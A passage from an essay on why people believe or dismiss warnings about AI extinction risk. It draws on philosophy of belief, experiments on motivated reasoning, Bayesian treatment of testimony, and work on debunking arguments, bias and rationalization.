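There may be no fact about whether some voters "really" believe in the danger, although the discussion so far has assumed there is. On the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's account, to believe something is to have a cluster of dispositions. A person who believes a bridge is closed will say so, be surprised to see cars on it, expect the ferry to be busy and take another road. Someone with only some of these dispositions is in a state that his *In-Between Believing* (2001) describes as neither quite believing nor quite failing to believe. Many of the 25% may be like this. They say extinction is likely and wouldn't be astonished by it, but the thought doesn't affect their plans or their votes. Asking whether they truly believe it would be like asking whether a man with thinning hair is truly bald. The account describes such people well, but it doesn't predict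 what they will do if the danger comes closer.

Neil Van Leeuwen, in *Religion as Make-Believe* (2023), distinguishes two attitudes that people call belief. Factual belief guides what a person does in every setting and changes with the evidence, whether they like it or not. What he calls credence (other philosophers use the word for a degree of confidence) guides them mainly in certain settings, such as a church, helps mark them as members of a group, and resists contrary evidence. A person who talks of doom among friends who share the fear, but never thinks of it when taking out a mortgage, may hold a credence. Coxon gave up money at work because of his fear, which looks more like factual belief. Critics such as Neil Levy reply that ordinary factual beliefs also come and go with the setting, so this pattern may not reveal a separate kind of attitude.

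The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people accept many claims without connecting them to the rest of what they know, and that such beliefs have little effect on behavior. His best-known example is the 2016 rumor that a Washington pizzeria was holding abused children captive. Many people said they believed it. One brought a gun to free the children, while some of the others left bad reviews. People have little reason to check a belief when holding it has no consequences for them, and Mercier expects them to become much more careful once a belief requires them to act.

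Mercier also argues from inaction, and his argument is better than the one about data centers. Anyone who thought children were locked in a basement could have kept calling the police, which would have been lawful and obviously useful. An ordinary voter who fears AI has no equivalent option. Mercier's theory fits the answers about top issues better, because the voter could easily have named AI and didn't.

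The same theories apply to skeptics. Suppose Frank tells his family that he isn't worried about AI. But he mutes news about it, gets irritated when his daughter brings it up, and has advised her against studying programming because machines will soon do it all. He may still be telling the truth. "I'm not worried" can mean that he thinks the danger is very unlikely, that he doesn't feel afraid, or that he has decided not to dwell on something he can't change. Someone who puts the risk at 5% could truthfully say it in either of the last two senses.

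Schwitzgebel would probably place Frank somewhere between believing and not believing that his family is safe. One of his examples is a man who is convinced by Stoic arguments that death is not bad but still trembles at it. If Frank scoffs at AI doom only among friends who also scoff, Van Leeuwen might see his confidence partly as a sign of loyalty. Mercier would emphasize that being wrong has not hurt Frank so far, so he has had little reason to examine his view.

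But Frank's behavior also fits a simpler explanation. He may have thought about extinction, found it far-fetched and become bored with the subject, while taking the threat to programmers' jobs seriously. His daughter could learn more by asking him how probable he thinks extinction is, by what date, and what would change his estimate than by watching whether he mutes the news.

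## Experiments on motivated reasoning and on AI warnings

Frank's daughter can't tell whether he mutes AI news because it bores him or frightens him. Psychologists study this kind of problem by showing the same evidence to people who have reason to want different conclusions. Most of these experiments concern other subjects, such as caffeine, gun control and climate change, so applying them to AI takes some inference.

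### Threatening news about coffee

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished wanting the right answer to a question from wanting a particular answer. When people only want the right answer, they usually think harder and make fewer mistakes. Kunda argued that even when they want a particular answer, they can't believe whatever they like. They search their memory for facts and rules that support it, and they accept it only if they find enough to persuade a neutral observer. Otherwise, they accept the unwelcome conclusion. They feel objective because they don't notice that their search was one-sided.

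Some of the early evidence for motivated reasoning was weak. In a 1965 study, smokers found the US Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking less convincing than nonsmokers did. Wishful thinking could explain this, but the smokers may instead have already believed that smoking was fairly safe, which may be why they smoked.

Kunda tried to avoid this problem in experiments published in 1987. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Consumption made no difference among men, although heavy consumers of both sexes had presumably heard the same things about caffeine. Among women, the difference appeared only when the article described the health risks as serious. So the extra doubt came only from people who would be in serious danger if the article were true.

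In a later experiment, Sherman and Kunda had people read a detailed account of a study on caffeine and a serious disease. People who didn't want to believe the result listed fewer of the study's strengths and rated its methods as less sound. Their motivation lowered their ratings, but they still rated the study's stronger parts above its weaker ones.

If this carries over to AI, a parent frightened by an extinction warning will look for a weak point in it rather than simply refuse to believe it. They will perhaps notice that Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a personal estimate, and stop looking. The weakness is real, and a parent who isn't frightened might notice it too.

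The caffeine experiment would be hard to repeat with extinction as the threat. Kunda needed the men as a comparison group because they had similar beliefs about caffeine but were not in danger, and nobody is exempt from extinction. Parents and childless people differ in age and much else, so comparing them wouldn't solve the problem. A researcher could vary the severity of the harm in the article, but even people with no fear should find the death of everyone less likely than the death of a few.

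### Guns, skin cream and a table of numbers

Wanting to be safe is only one possible motive. People may also want to keep believing what their friends and political allies believe. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested for this with a difficult problem about data. In the spring of 2013 they gave it to 1,111 American adults, whom YouGov had recruited. Some of them read about an experiment with a new skin cream and saw a table like this one:

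| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

About 75% of the patients who used the cream got better, compared with about 84% of those who didn't, so the cream users did worse. Many people conclude that the cream works because 223 is the biggest number. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which reversed the right answer. Two more groups saw the numbers in a table about cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns, with columns for whether crime fell or rose.

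Of the participants, 59% got the answer wrong. In the skin cream versions, people who had scored well on a separate numeracy test did better, and politics made no meaningful difference. In the gun versions, being good with numbers helped mainly when the right answer suited people's politics. Participants were more likely to find the right answer if it suited their politics than if it went against them, by 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy scores and 45 points among people with high scores. Kahan and colleagues' explanation is that numerate people check their first impression when they dislike it and accept it when they like it.

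The researchers think this is rational in a narrow sense. Being wrong about gun laws does a person almost no harm, because their one vote won't change the law, but disagreeing with everyone they know can lose them friends. They also stress that the effect is rare, because very few factual questions become signs of group loyalty. Americans don't divide politically over whether antibiotics work, for example.

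Later studies have not supported the most famous part of the result, that numeracy makes the bias worse. Even in the original data, the difference between 45 and 25 points had a margin of error of 16 points. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) did not find that the political gap grew with numeracy. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample. The evidence that clever people are especially good at fooling themselves is therefore much weaker than the claim's popularity suggests. These studies cast less doubt on the simpler claim that politics affects how people read data.

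None of this research was about AI. The belief that AI might kill everyone meets one of the conditions Kahan and colleagues describe, since a parent's opinion has almost no effect on the danger. The other condition is that the belief signals political loyalty, and it is less clear that this one is met. The recent gap between liberals and conservatives may mean the belief is starting to become such a signal, but most people in both parties still think AI is developing too quickly. If the gap becomes entrenched, Kahan's theory predicts that conservatives will check an alarming chart of AI progress more carefully than a reassuring one, and that liberals will do the reverse.

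### Disliking the remedy

People may also doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) tested this in four studies. In one, people read a scientific statement about how much temperatures would rise, then evaluated a policy for dealing with it. When the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, 22% of Republicans said they believed temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement said. When the policy relied on the free market, for example through new green technology, 55% did. The policy made no difference to Democrats.

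Supporters of gun control reacted the same way as Republicans. In the study on crime, they were more likely to play down the problem when they disliked the remedy. "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem," Campbell said in Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014).

Warnings about AI usually come with a proposed remedy. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose goes well beyond what most libertarians want governments to do. By analogy with the climate result, a person who dislikes regulation might find the danger more believable if the proposed remedy were, say, private insurance. Someone who has wanted to break up the big technology companies for years might believe the warning too readily because they like the remedy. An engineer at an AI company might dislike the remedy because it would mean leaving their job.

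There is a hint of this in Field's survey of experts. He asked them what they found most implausible or problematic about a text on AI he had given them. One replied that the United States was foolishly copying Europe by restricting AI development while enemy nations overtook it. The expert was objecting to a policy, which leaves open whether AI is dangerous. But Field had also asked what was "problematic", so the expert may have understood the difference between opposing the policy and denying the danger.

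Solution aversion probably explains less about the American public's views on AI than on climate change, since even most Republicans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. People who want more regulation have no reason to avoid it by denying the danger. The explanation better fits the minority who oppose any new rules and people who would have to give up their work.

### Looking away

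Economists and psychologists have found that people often avoid learning bad news about themselves, particularly if they can't do much with it. A frightened parent may be in this position because no remedy is available.

Huntington's disease is a clear case. It is a fatal inherited brain disease, and each child of a person with it has a 50% chance of inheriting it. A genetic test gives an almost certain answer at little cost, but there is no cure. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) found that few people at risk take the test before they have symptoms. Those who had not taken it were too optimistic about their health and made decisions about matters such as retirement as if they didn't have the disease.

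For *Fantasy and Dread* (2017), Ganguly and Tasoff let participants pay to avoid being tested for either of two types of herpes. Participants were three times as likely to avoid the test for the type that people fear more. If dread makes people avoid information, they should be strongly inclined to avoid news about human extinction.

Frank's muting of AI news fits this pattern, but the herpes and Huntington's research doesn't show that the pattern explains his behavior. A blood test gives a definite answer, whereas a year of reading about AI would leave him with conflicting estimates, so he might reasonably decide that the subject would upset him without telling him much. Muting the news also doesn't mean he has rejected the warnings. If he put the risk at 5% before, he may still put it at 5%. The Huntington's result is a reason to suspect, though, that some people who avoid information also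 become more inclined to think they are safe.

A related theory concerns people who have already seen a warning and can no longer avoid it. The communication researcher Kim Witte argued in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992) that frightened people act against a danger if they think they can do something effective. If they think they can't, they try to control their fear instead, for instance by denying the danger. The remedy offered in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a treaty, which most readers may feel they can do little to bring about, so the theory suggests that some of them might deny the danger.

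The evidence that frightening messages backfire is not strong. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 papers, mostly on health. It found that such messages generally worked, worked better when they told people what to do, and did not backfire under any conditions the researchers could identify.

The results for climate change are less consistent. In an influential 2011 experiment, dire messages that offered no solution increased skepticism among people who strongly believed that the world is just. *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021) returned to that experiment and noted that psychologists disagree about whether dire messages raise or lower belief. *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults* (Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues) repeated an experiment in which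 a threatening message had made young adults more worried about the climate and more willing to campaign. It used the same materials and a similar sample but found neither effect. So it would be rash to tell people who warn about AI either that fear will persuade the public or that it will drive the public into denial.

### Different trust, and no motive at all

Most of these experiments have a weakness that psychologists were already arguing about in the 1970s. When people treat two pieces of evidence differently, they may want one of them to be true, but it may also fit better with what they already believed. If a bathroom scale shows that an ordinary cat weighs 40 kilograms, the cat's owner will doubt the scale because they already know roughly what cats weigh, regardless of what they want theirs to weigh.

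James Druckman and Mary McGrath made the objection in detail for climate change in their review *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019). They concluded that the evidence fits equally well with another theory, that people try to form accurate beliefs but differ in what they consider credible evidence. A conservative who distrusts university scientists and a liberal who trusts them will respond differently to the same report, even if neither prefers a particular answer.

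Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, explained why two standard kinds of experiment can't easily distinguish politically motivated reasoning from reasoning that aims at accuracy. In outcome switching, which Kahan and colleagues used, everyone reads about the same methods but different people see opposite results. In a party-cue experiment, everyone reads the same information but different people are told that different politicians endorse it. Researchers want to vary only whether the conclusion is politically welcome, but switching the result also changes how surprising it is, and switching the politician also changes how much people trust the source. A person who cares only about accuracy should respond to surprise and trust, so Tappin and colleagues conclude that these designs often don't justify a claim about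 motive.

The same objection applies to warnings about AI. Suppose Gina and Henry both think there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that AI is an imminent danger. Then they hear that several people who work at AI companies have warned of extinction. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, each should multiply their odds by the chance of hearing such warnings if the danger is real, divided by the chance of hearing them if it isn't.

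| | Chance of warnings if the danger is real | Chance of warnings if it isn't | Ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gina | 60% | 20% | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Henry | 60% | 60% | 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |

Gina thinks insiders would rarely warn of extinction without cause. Henry thinks AI companies and their staff would talk about extinction either way, because it makes their products sound powerful. Both reason correctly from what they trust. A researcher who knew that Henry disliked regulation, and saw that the warnings had no effect on him, could easily mistake his reasoning for motivated reasoning.

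A wish could still have influenced the numbers Henry put into the calculation. He may have heard the insiders' warnings first and only then decided that they would warn whether or not the danger was real. One check is to ask what he would have concluded if they had kept quiet. On his figures, silence is equally likely either way, so his estimate should have stayed at 10%. If he would have taken silence as a sign of safety, he is applying a double standard.

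Gina can take the same test. On her figures, the chance of silence is 40% if the danger is real and 80% if it isn't, so silence should have halved her odds that the danger is real and lowered her estimate to about 5%. If silence would instead have made her suspect a cover-up and worry more, then she was going to worry more whatever happened, and a consistent person can't expect that.

In *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand tried to separate motive from prior belief. They ran three studies of the usual kind but adjusted for participants' prior beliefs about the facts. Political identity still had an effect of its own, so prior beliefs don't fully explain the results. More sophisticated thinkers relied more on their prior factual beliefs but were not more influenced by their politics. Kahan and colleagues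 may have picked up this greater reliance on prior beliefs.

A better approach is to create the motive in the experiment and assign it at random. Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, did this with 4,000 American adults. Some participants could keep $20 that would otherwise have gone to fighting climate change. Others could only choose how to divide $20 between two climate charities. The researchers then surprised both groups by asking them to guess how many climate scientists out of 100 doubt that humans are the main cause of global warming, and paid them for accuracy. Someone who has just kept money that would have gone to fighting climate change has a reason to think that many scientists are doubtful.

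About 41% took the money, so many people had something to excuse. But the average guess in the group that could take it was 33.3 scientists, compared with 35.6 in the other group. The difference was small enough to be chance, and it was in the opposite direction from what the researchers had predicted. The results still allow for an average distortion in the predicted direction, but of less than one scientist in 100. If only the people who took the money distorted their guesses, that would be about two scientists each.

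The researchers offered other participants a choice of two short videos, one that followed the science and one that downplayed climate change. If guilt makes people look for comforting information, those who could take the money should have picked the second video more often. They picked it 49.7% of the time, compared with 51.5% for those who couldn't take the money.

Stoetzer and Zimmermann's study is the best evidence here against a large role for self-interest, but it tested only a small, brief incentive. An engineer who has spent ten years building AI has more at stake than $20, and has had far more time to develop an excuse than someone filling in a survey. The study also didn't test loyalty to a party or fear for one's children. An AI version would be easy to run, with the $20 going to a charity that works on AI safety, but even a clear result would be weak evidence about people whose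 income depends on the answer.

### What warnings about AI do to the people who read them

Researchers have tested AI messages mostly to see whether they change minds, and less to find out why some people resist them. The largest of these studies, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), tested a common complaint among skeptics, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Its three experiments in the United States and Britain had 10,800 participants in total. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, some about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and some about AI's benefits.

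People who read the catastrophic headlines became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. This agrees with the correlations between worries in the Clearer Thinking survey, but it is better evidence because Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random. Participants were much more worried about present harms than about extinction.

Their result counts against the distraction argument as a claim about the public. It also shows that a few headlines can make people more concerned about an AI catastrophe, at least briefly, so the public as a whole doesn't simply dismiss such messages. It doesn't show how journalists, legislators or charities divide their time and money, which are more limited than a reader's capacity for worry.

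The experts who each read one of Field's four texts barely changed their views. Field suggests that people may be defensive and that the two worldviews he identified are robust, but his test was too small to support this. Each text had about 22 readers. If their answers varied as much as they did before the reading, the average answers for two texts would have had to differ by about 0.7 points on the five-point scale to stand out from chance.

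Effects that large would be surprising. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested ten well-known messages about climate change on 13,544 Americans. Six of the messages changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points. Four points out of 100 corresponds to 0.16 on Field's scale, and he would have needed roughly 900 readers for each text to have a good chance of detecting an effect of that size. Clearer Thinking's long descriptions of AI problems had about the same effect. Messages about AI may therefore change attitudes only slightly, about as much as messages about the climate do.

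Field's readers rated the passage by Stuart Russell as the most plausible and convincing, though the differences between the texts were not statistically reliable either. In three of the four comments that Field quotes, readers criticized the evidence or the reasoning. One objected to extending the line on a graph, because the same method would eventually predict transistors smaller than the laws of physics allow. This is a fair objection, and a person could raise it with or without a motive to reject the warning.

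Who delivers a message may matter as much as its content. In Engagious' tests, warnings from the heads of AI companies persuaded liberals more than conservatives. This result concerns AI directly, but Druckman and McGrath's objection fully applies, because liberals and conservatives may have wanted different conclusions or may have had different opinions of the messengers.

The same problem would arise with a party cue. Suppose a researcher reminded half of a group of Republicans that Trump opposes slowing AI down, and that half then rated extinction as less likely than the other half did. Some of them might be showing loyalty, but others might assume that a president receives secret briefings on AI and knows something they don't. They would then be doing what Gina did when she listened to insiders.

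In the climate study by Voelkel and colleagues, the messages worked about equally well on Republicans and Democrats, contrary to theories of targeted messaging. This suggests that party may affect people's responses less than many campaigners assume. None of the ten messages increased donations to environmental causes. If that carries over to AI, a good message might get a few more people to tell a pollster they are worried without getting them to act.

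To learn whether people resist bad news about AI because it is bad, a researcher would need a design in which prior beliefs can't matter. The researcher could ask about a figure people don't know, such as the median chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment that AI researchers gave in the AI Impacts survey. Each participant makes a guess that they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. They then get a message that the true figure is higher or lower than their guess. They know that the source of the message is either always right or always wrong, and they judge which.

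Suppose Henry guesses 3%. He considers the truth equally likely to be above or below that, so he has no more reason to believe one message than the other. If people like him usually trust "lower" and distrust "higher", their prior beliefs can't explain it, but a wish to be safe could. If people like Gina do the opposite, they may have a stake in the danger being real. The design works only for questions whose answers the researcher knows, so it can test how people treat news about what experts believe, but not how they judge whether AI will kill anyone.

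## Whether a suspect motive discredits an objection

Suppose someone ran that experiment and found that people like Henry trust "lower" and distrust "higher" only because they want to be safe. Henry would learn something about himself, but he might still be right to object that people at AI companies would talk about extinction whether or not the danger was real.

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian essayist, made up a name for one form of it in an essay that Lewisiana, a website about his work, dates to 1941. He called it Bulverism, after an imaginary boy named Ezekiel Bulver. In the passage that Worldview Bulletin reprints, Ezekiel's father is arguing that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Ezekiel, aged five, realizes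 that he will never need to refute anybody. He can assume that his opponents are wrong and explain how they came to be so silly. (His father was right about triangles.)

Lewis thought people should show that someone is wrong before they explain why. In a passage quoted by Futility Closet (2023), he compares this to checking a sum. Working through the sum is the only way to find out whether the total is right, and the psychology of the person who added it up becomes interesting only if there is a mistake. A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes him also complaining that Bulverists think they have reasons for their own beliefs while their opponents' beliefs merely have causes, although all beliefs have causes, including true ones.

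Lewis's advice is good for anyone who can check the argument. Most parents can't check whether a training method gives an AI system the right goals, so when Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun contradict each other, parents have to decide whom to trust without being able to show that either man is wrong. Following Lewis strictly would mean ignoring everything they know about the two men, like ignoring that the person recommending a used car is also selling it.

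### When the origin of a belief counts against it

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose, more or less on a whim, to study at Oxford rather than Harvard. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between sentences that are true because of what they mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and those that are true because of how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. It disturbed Cohen that he might hold his view because he went to Oxford.

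Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, uses Cohen's case to ask when a discovery like this should make a person less confident. She calls an influence irrelevant if it affected a belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. If every such influence made a belief unjustified, people would have to give up nearly everything they believe, because upbringing affects almost all of it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin took the opposite view, that if Cohen has good reasons for his belief, he can keep it and count himself lucky to have gone to the right university. Vavova thinks this can't be right in general, because it would also let someone go on believing that Portland is the capital of Maine after learning that a hypnotist had made them believe it.

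Her own position rests on an imaginary experiment. A volunteer watches a video, reads some data about pet therapy for chronically ill old people, finds the data overwhelming and buys her grandmother a puppy. Then the experimenters email her to say that half of the volunteers saw hidden cues in the video favoring one reading of the data, and that all of them came to believe that reading. They won't tell her which half she was in. She can't reasonably reply that the data really were overwhelming and that she was lucky not to see the cues, because the volunteers who did see them would say the same.

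To work out how much confidence she should lose, suppose she began at 50% and that, without the cues, she would be convinced 90% of the time if pet therapy works and 10% of the time if it doesn't. Before the email, she should have been 90% confident. The cues convince people whether or not the therapy works. With an even chance that she saw them, she had a 95% chance of being convinced if the therapy works and a 55% chance if it doesn't, so her confidence should fall to 95/(95 + 55), or about 63%. That is still above the 50% she started with, and the email gives no evidence that pet therapy fails.

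A debunking argument is an argument that a belief is unjustified because of how it came about. Vavova thinks such an argument succeeds only to the extent that it gives the believer good reason to expect a mistake, and that this reason must not depend on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. She rejects the stricter rule that people should lose confidence unless they can independently show that they are reliable. Nobody can show that about all their beliefs at once, so the rule would lead to doubt about everything.

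Roger White raised this problem in 2010, and suggested that the worry about irrelevant influences is really a worry about disagreement with other intelligent people. Vavova replies that if a dictator brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree, but their beliefs would still be suspect.

By her test, Cohen should worry if he thinks Oxford and Harvard train philosophers equally well, because at least one of them is leading its students into error, and it could be his. But he could stay confident if he knew, for example, that Harvard's leading professor was extremely charismatic and Oxford's was a bore, since Harvard's students would be more likely to adopt their teacher's mistakes.

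Politics can be an influence of this kind. In YouGov's September 2026 poll, 44% of conservatives and 61% of liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity. Suppose politics explains the whole gap, making some conservatives less concerned and none more so. Then 17 of every 56 unconcerned conservatives would have been concerned if they had been liberals. An unconcerned conservative who thinks the two groups judge technology equally well therefore has some independent reason to suspect a mistake, but on these figures there is a 70% chance that politics made no difference in their case. A concerned liberal is in almost the same position, since 17 of every 61 would have been unconcerned if they had been conservatives. Neither has any reason from the poll to think that the other side is right.

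### The argument, the speaker and the believer

Iris, an engineer at an AI company, would have to leave a well-paid job if she came to think that AI was about to kill people. She tells her neighbors that the danger is negligible because engineers test every system before release and fix the problems they find. Her motive could count against her argument, her word, or her own confidence, and it affects each differently.

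The argument is as good as it would be if someone with no stake had made it. If its premises are true and support the conclusion, then her salary doesn't matter. (The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream about a snake, and other chemists could test it all the same.)

But an argument often contains testimony. The neighbors can see that Iris's conclusion depends on the tests catching the dangerous problems, but they have only her word that the tests do. People with a motive also search harder for arguments for the side they favor. Iris would probably have found a plausible objection to the warnings even if AI were very dangerous, so her neighbors learn little from her having one and still need to consider whether it is right.

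A listener has to take an estimate such as Hubinger's "more than 10%" almost entirely on trust, because there is no calculation to check. The same is true of a skeptic's assurance that the chance is tiny. The speaker's motives therefore matter more in these cases than when someone explains instrumental convergence, an argument the listener can think through alone.

A motive weakens someone's testimony to the extent that they would have said the same thing if the facts were different. The table uses invented figures to compare Iris with an engineer who has no stake in the answer.

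| | Says AI is safe, if it is | Says AI is safe, if it is dangerous | Hearing "safe" multiplies the odds of safety by | Hearing "dangerous" multiplies the odds of danger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 90% | 30% | 3 | 7 |
| Stake in AI being safe | 99% | 80% | 1.2 | 20 |

On these figures, reassurance from Iris is almost no evidence of safety, but a warning from her would be stronger evidence of danger than one from the neutral engineer. For a campaigner whose income depends on the danger, the reverse is true, and a statement that the risk had been exaggerated would be much more informative than another warning.

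Pressure from colleagues can also make several experts' agreement little better evidence than one expert's opinion. *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI*, a forum post, imagines a young researcher called Ada at a technology conference. She has slides about existential risk, but after two respected speakers reassure the audience, she is afraid of looking foolish and skips them. Someone in the audience who counted three calm experts would be double-counting, because Ada's apparent calm came from the first two speakers' confidence. Among people who expect catastrophe, a researcher with a low estimate might keep quiet for the same reason.

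Whether Iris herself should be confident is a separate question. Her salary gives her an independent reason to suspect a mistake, and she can't remove it by rechecking her argument and finding it convincing, just as the volunteer couldn't by rereading the data. But she doesn't know how much the salary has influenced her, so she has no obvious correction to make. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi (2023) discusses "gray cases", in which learning about an influence causes worry but doesn't justify giving up the belief. Yarandi thinks the worry can still be a reason to act. Iris might, for example, ask someone outside the industry to examine the test results and go on believing that AI is safe in the meantime.

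### Showing that someone is biased

All this assumes that the accusation of bias is true. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, argues that people often have much less reason to make that accusation than they think. Being biased about a question means having a tendency to get it wrong, so a biased person may still be right, and an accuser needs evidence of the tendency.

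Disagreement alone is poor evidence that an opponent is biased, though it is the most tempting kind. Someone might reason that they are right about AI, that their opponents are clever and know the same facts, and that only bias can explain their opponents' mistake. Ballantyne points out that this reasoning would let anyone dismiss any opponent, even one who knew far more.

It is more reasonable to blame an objector's thinking when the evidence against the objection is overwhelming. Members of the Flat Earth Society have seen the photographs from space, so it is fair to conclude that something has gone wrong with their thinking. There is no comparable evidence that AI will soon kill most people, or that it won't.

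People can also point to a known source of bias. In an example that Ballantyne takes from the philosopher David Christensen, a man at a school music contest thinks Aksel played better than Kirsten, and then turns out to be Aksel's father. Anyone can discount his opinion without first settling who played better. But Ballantyne adds that if the father is also a professional contest judge trained to avoid favoritism, the listener may no longer have reason to consider him biased. People seldom look for facts about their opponents that would weaken a charge of bias. For example, an AI engineer's salary may bias her, but if her job is to find dangerous behavior, she also gets credit for reporting it.

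The last approach is to conclude that the other side must be biased because you aren't. The philosopher Richard Fumerton admits to reasoning this way about colleagues and concedes that it makes him sound like "a bit of a jerk". Ballantyne thinks most people do it without admitting it, and that research on the "bias blind spot" gives them good reason to stop. People see bias in others more readily than in themselves, partly because they judge others by their behavior and themselves by introspection, which usually doesn't reveal biases. In one experiment, students who opposed the American president's decision to invade Iraq attributed it more to self-interest than students who supported it did. Other experiments found that people sometimes overestimate how biased others are.

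Ballantyne compares this to flying a small plane at high altitude, where lack of oxygen ruins a pilot's judgment without the pilot noticing. A pilot who has just worked out how much fuel is left can't confirm the answer by feeling sure of it. The physiologist J. S. Haldane and his collaborators studied the effect by sitting in a steel chamber while a pump removed the air. Two of them had planned to stay for an hour, but onlookers let air back in after seeing that they had turned blue and could hardly stand, and one of the two complained about it in his notes.

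People arguing about AI have no check for bias as reliable as a pilot's oxygen meter. Psychologists recommend arguing against one's own first judgment, but this can leave people more convinced they were right. Ballantyne prefers something like recusal, where people who may be biased let others decide, but he isn't sure how it would work for beliefs. In the meantime, he thinks people should be less confident in their controversial views, since they can't dismiss as many opponents as they would like.

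### How to recognize rationalization

Iris may have reached her view by rationalizing. The main example in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis 2016) is Dana, whose newspaper seller mistakenly gives her a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. She wants to keep it, so she tells herself that he should be more careful, that his papers were wet last week, and that everybody does it. If someone else had received the extra money, she would have thought it plainly wrong for them to keep it. Rationalization in this sense starts with a preference that is not evidence for the conclusion. The preference distorts the person's search for reasons, and the person doesn't mention it when giving those reasons.

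Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest detecting rationalization by asking whether the person would be about as confident if the stated reason were unavailable, and whether they would have found that reason good enough if they had not wanted the conclusion.

If Iris learned that the tests miss most dangerous behavior and immediately said that AI is decades from being dangerous anyway, the first question would make her look bad. But a person with five good reasons to think the earth is round also stays confident after losing one. Schwitzgebel and Ellis treat the questions as symptoms to look for, not as a definition. The second question is more revealing but harder to answer, because nobody can remove Iris's preference and see what she thinks. One substitute is to ask what she would say if a chemical company defended a new pesticide with the same argument.

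Hoping to find a flaw isn't always wrong. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine a study by an ice cream manufacturers' group that finds that eating lots of ice cream adds three years to people's lives. A reader who looks for the mistake has good grounds for expecting one. Henry may be just as justified when he reads an AI company's statement with the same suspicion. He would be rationalizing only if his suspicion came from something like the wish to be safe rather than from what he knows about companies.

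In a 2018 blog post, Schwitzgebel and Ellis wrote that rationalization, like crime, requires a motive and an opportunity. Arguments about AI risk provide plenty of opportunity, because they depend on many judgments of plausibility that nobody can easily check. Their paper notes that small biases in several such judgments can add up to a large one. If each of the five steps of the imminent-danger claim is given a probability of 80%, the whole claim has a probability of 33%. Without making any single step look unreasonable, a wish to be safe could lower each figure by ten points and bring the total down to 17%, or a wish to be proved right could raise each by ten points and bring it up to 59%.

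Expertise doesn't seem to protect people much from rationalizing. When Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave moral dilemmas to professional philosophers, the order of the dilemmas affected their judgments as much as other people's. Afterward, the philosophers were also at least as likely as other people to endorse general principles that made those judgments look consistent. Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest that skill at arguing may even make rationalization worse, but they rely partly on Dan Kahan's work, which later studies have not supported on this point.

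They also warn that accusing others of rationalizing can itself be a rationalization, since it gives the accuser an excuse to ignore them. And someone who began by rationalizing may later find good reasons for the same belief and come to hold it because of them. If Iris studies the tests for five years and finds that they work well, it no longer matters much that she first trusted them because she liked her job.

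### Reasonable people with different sources

If motives influence so many beliefs and people can't detect that influence in themselves, perhaps nobody is entitled to confidence about anything controversial. Carter and McKenna's *Skepticism Motivated* argues that politically motivated reasoning raises three distinct skeptical challenges, and that these affect how much intellectual humility people owe. McKenna's *Irrelevant Cultural Influences on Belief* addresses psychologists' claim that cultural background drives attitudes to politically contested science, such as global warming.

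Even if the challenges succeed, they apply only where there is evidence that motives affect beliefs. Someone who learns that party loyalty distorts views on gun control has an independent reason to doubt their own view on gun control, but not their view on whether antibiotics work. The evidence that motives distort beliefs about AI is mostly indirect, and experiments on other topics have had mixed results. So people have some reason to be cautious about their own estimates of the risk from AI, but not to think that no estimate can be better than another.

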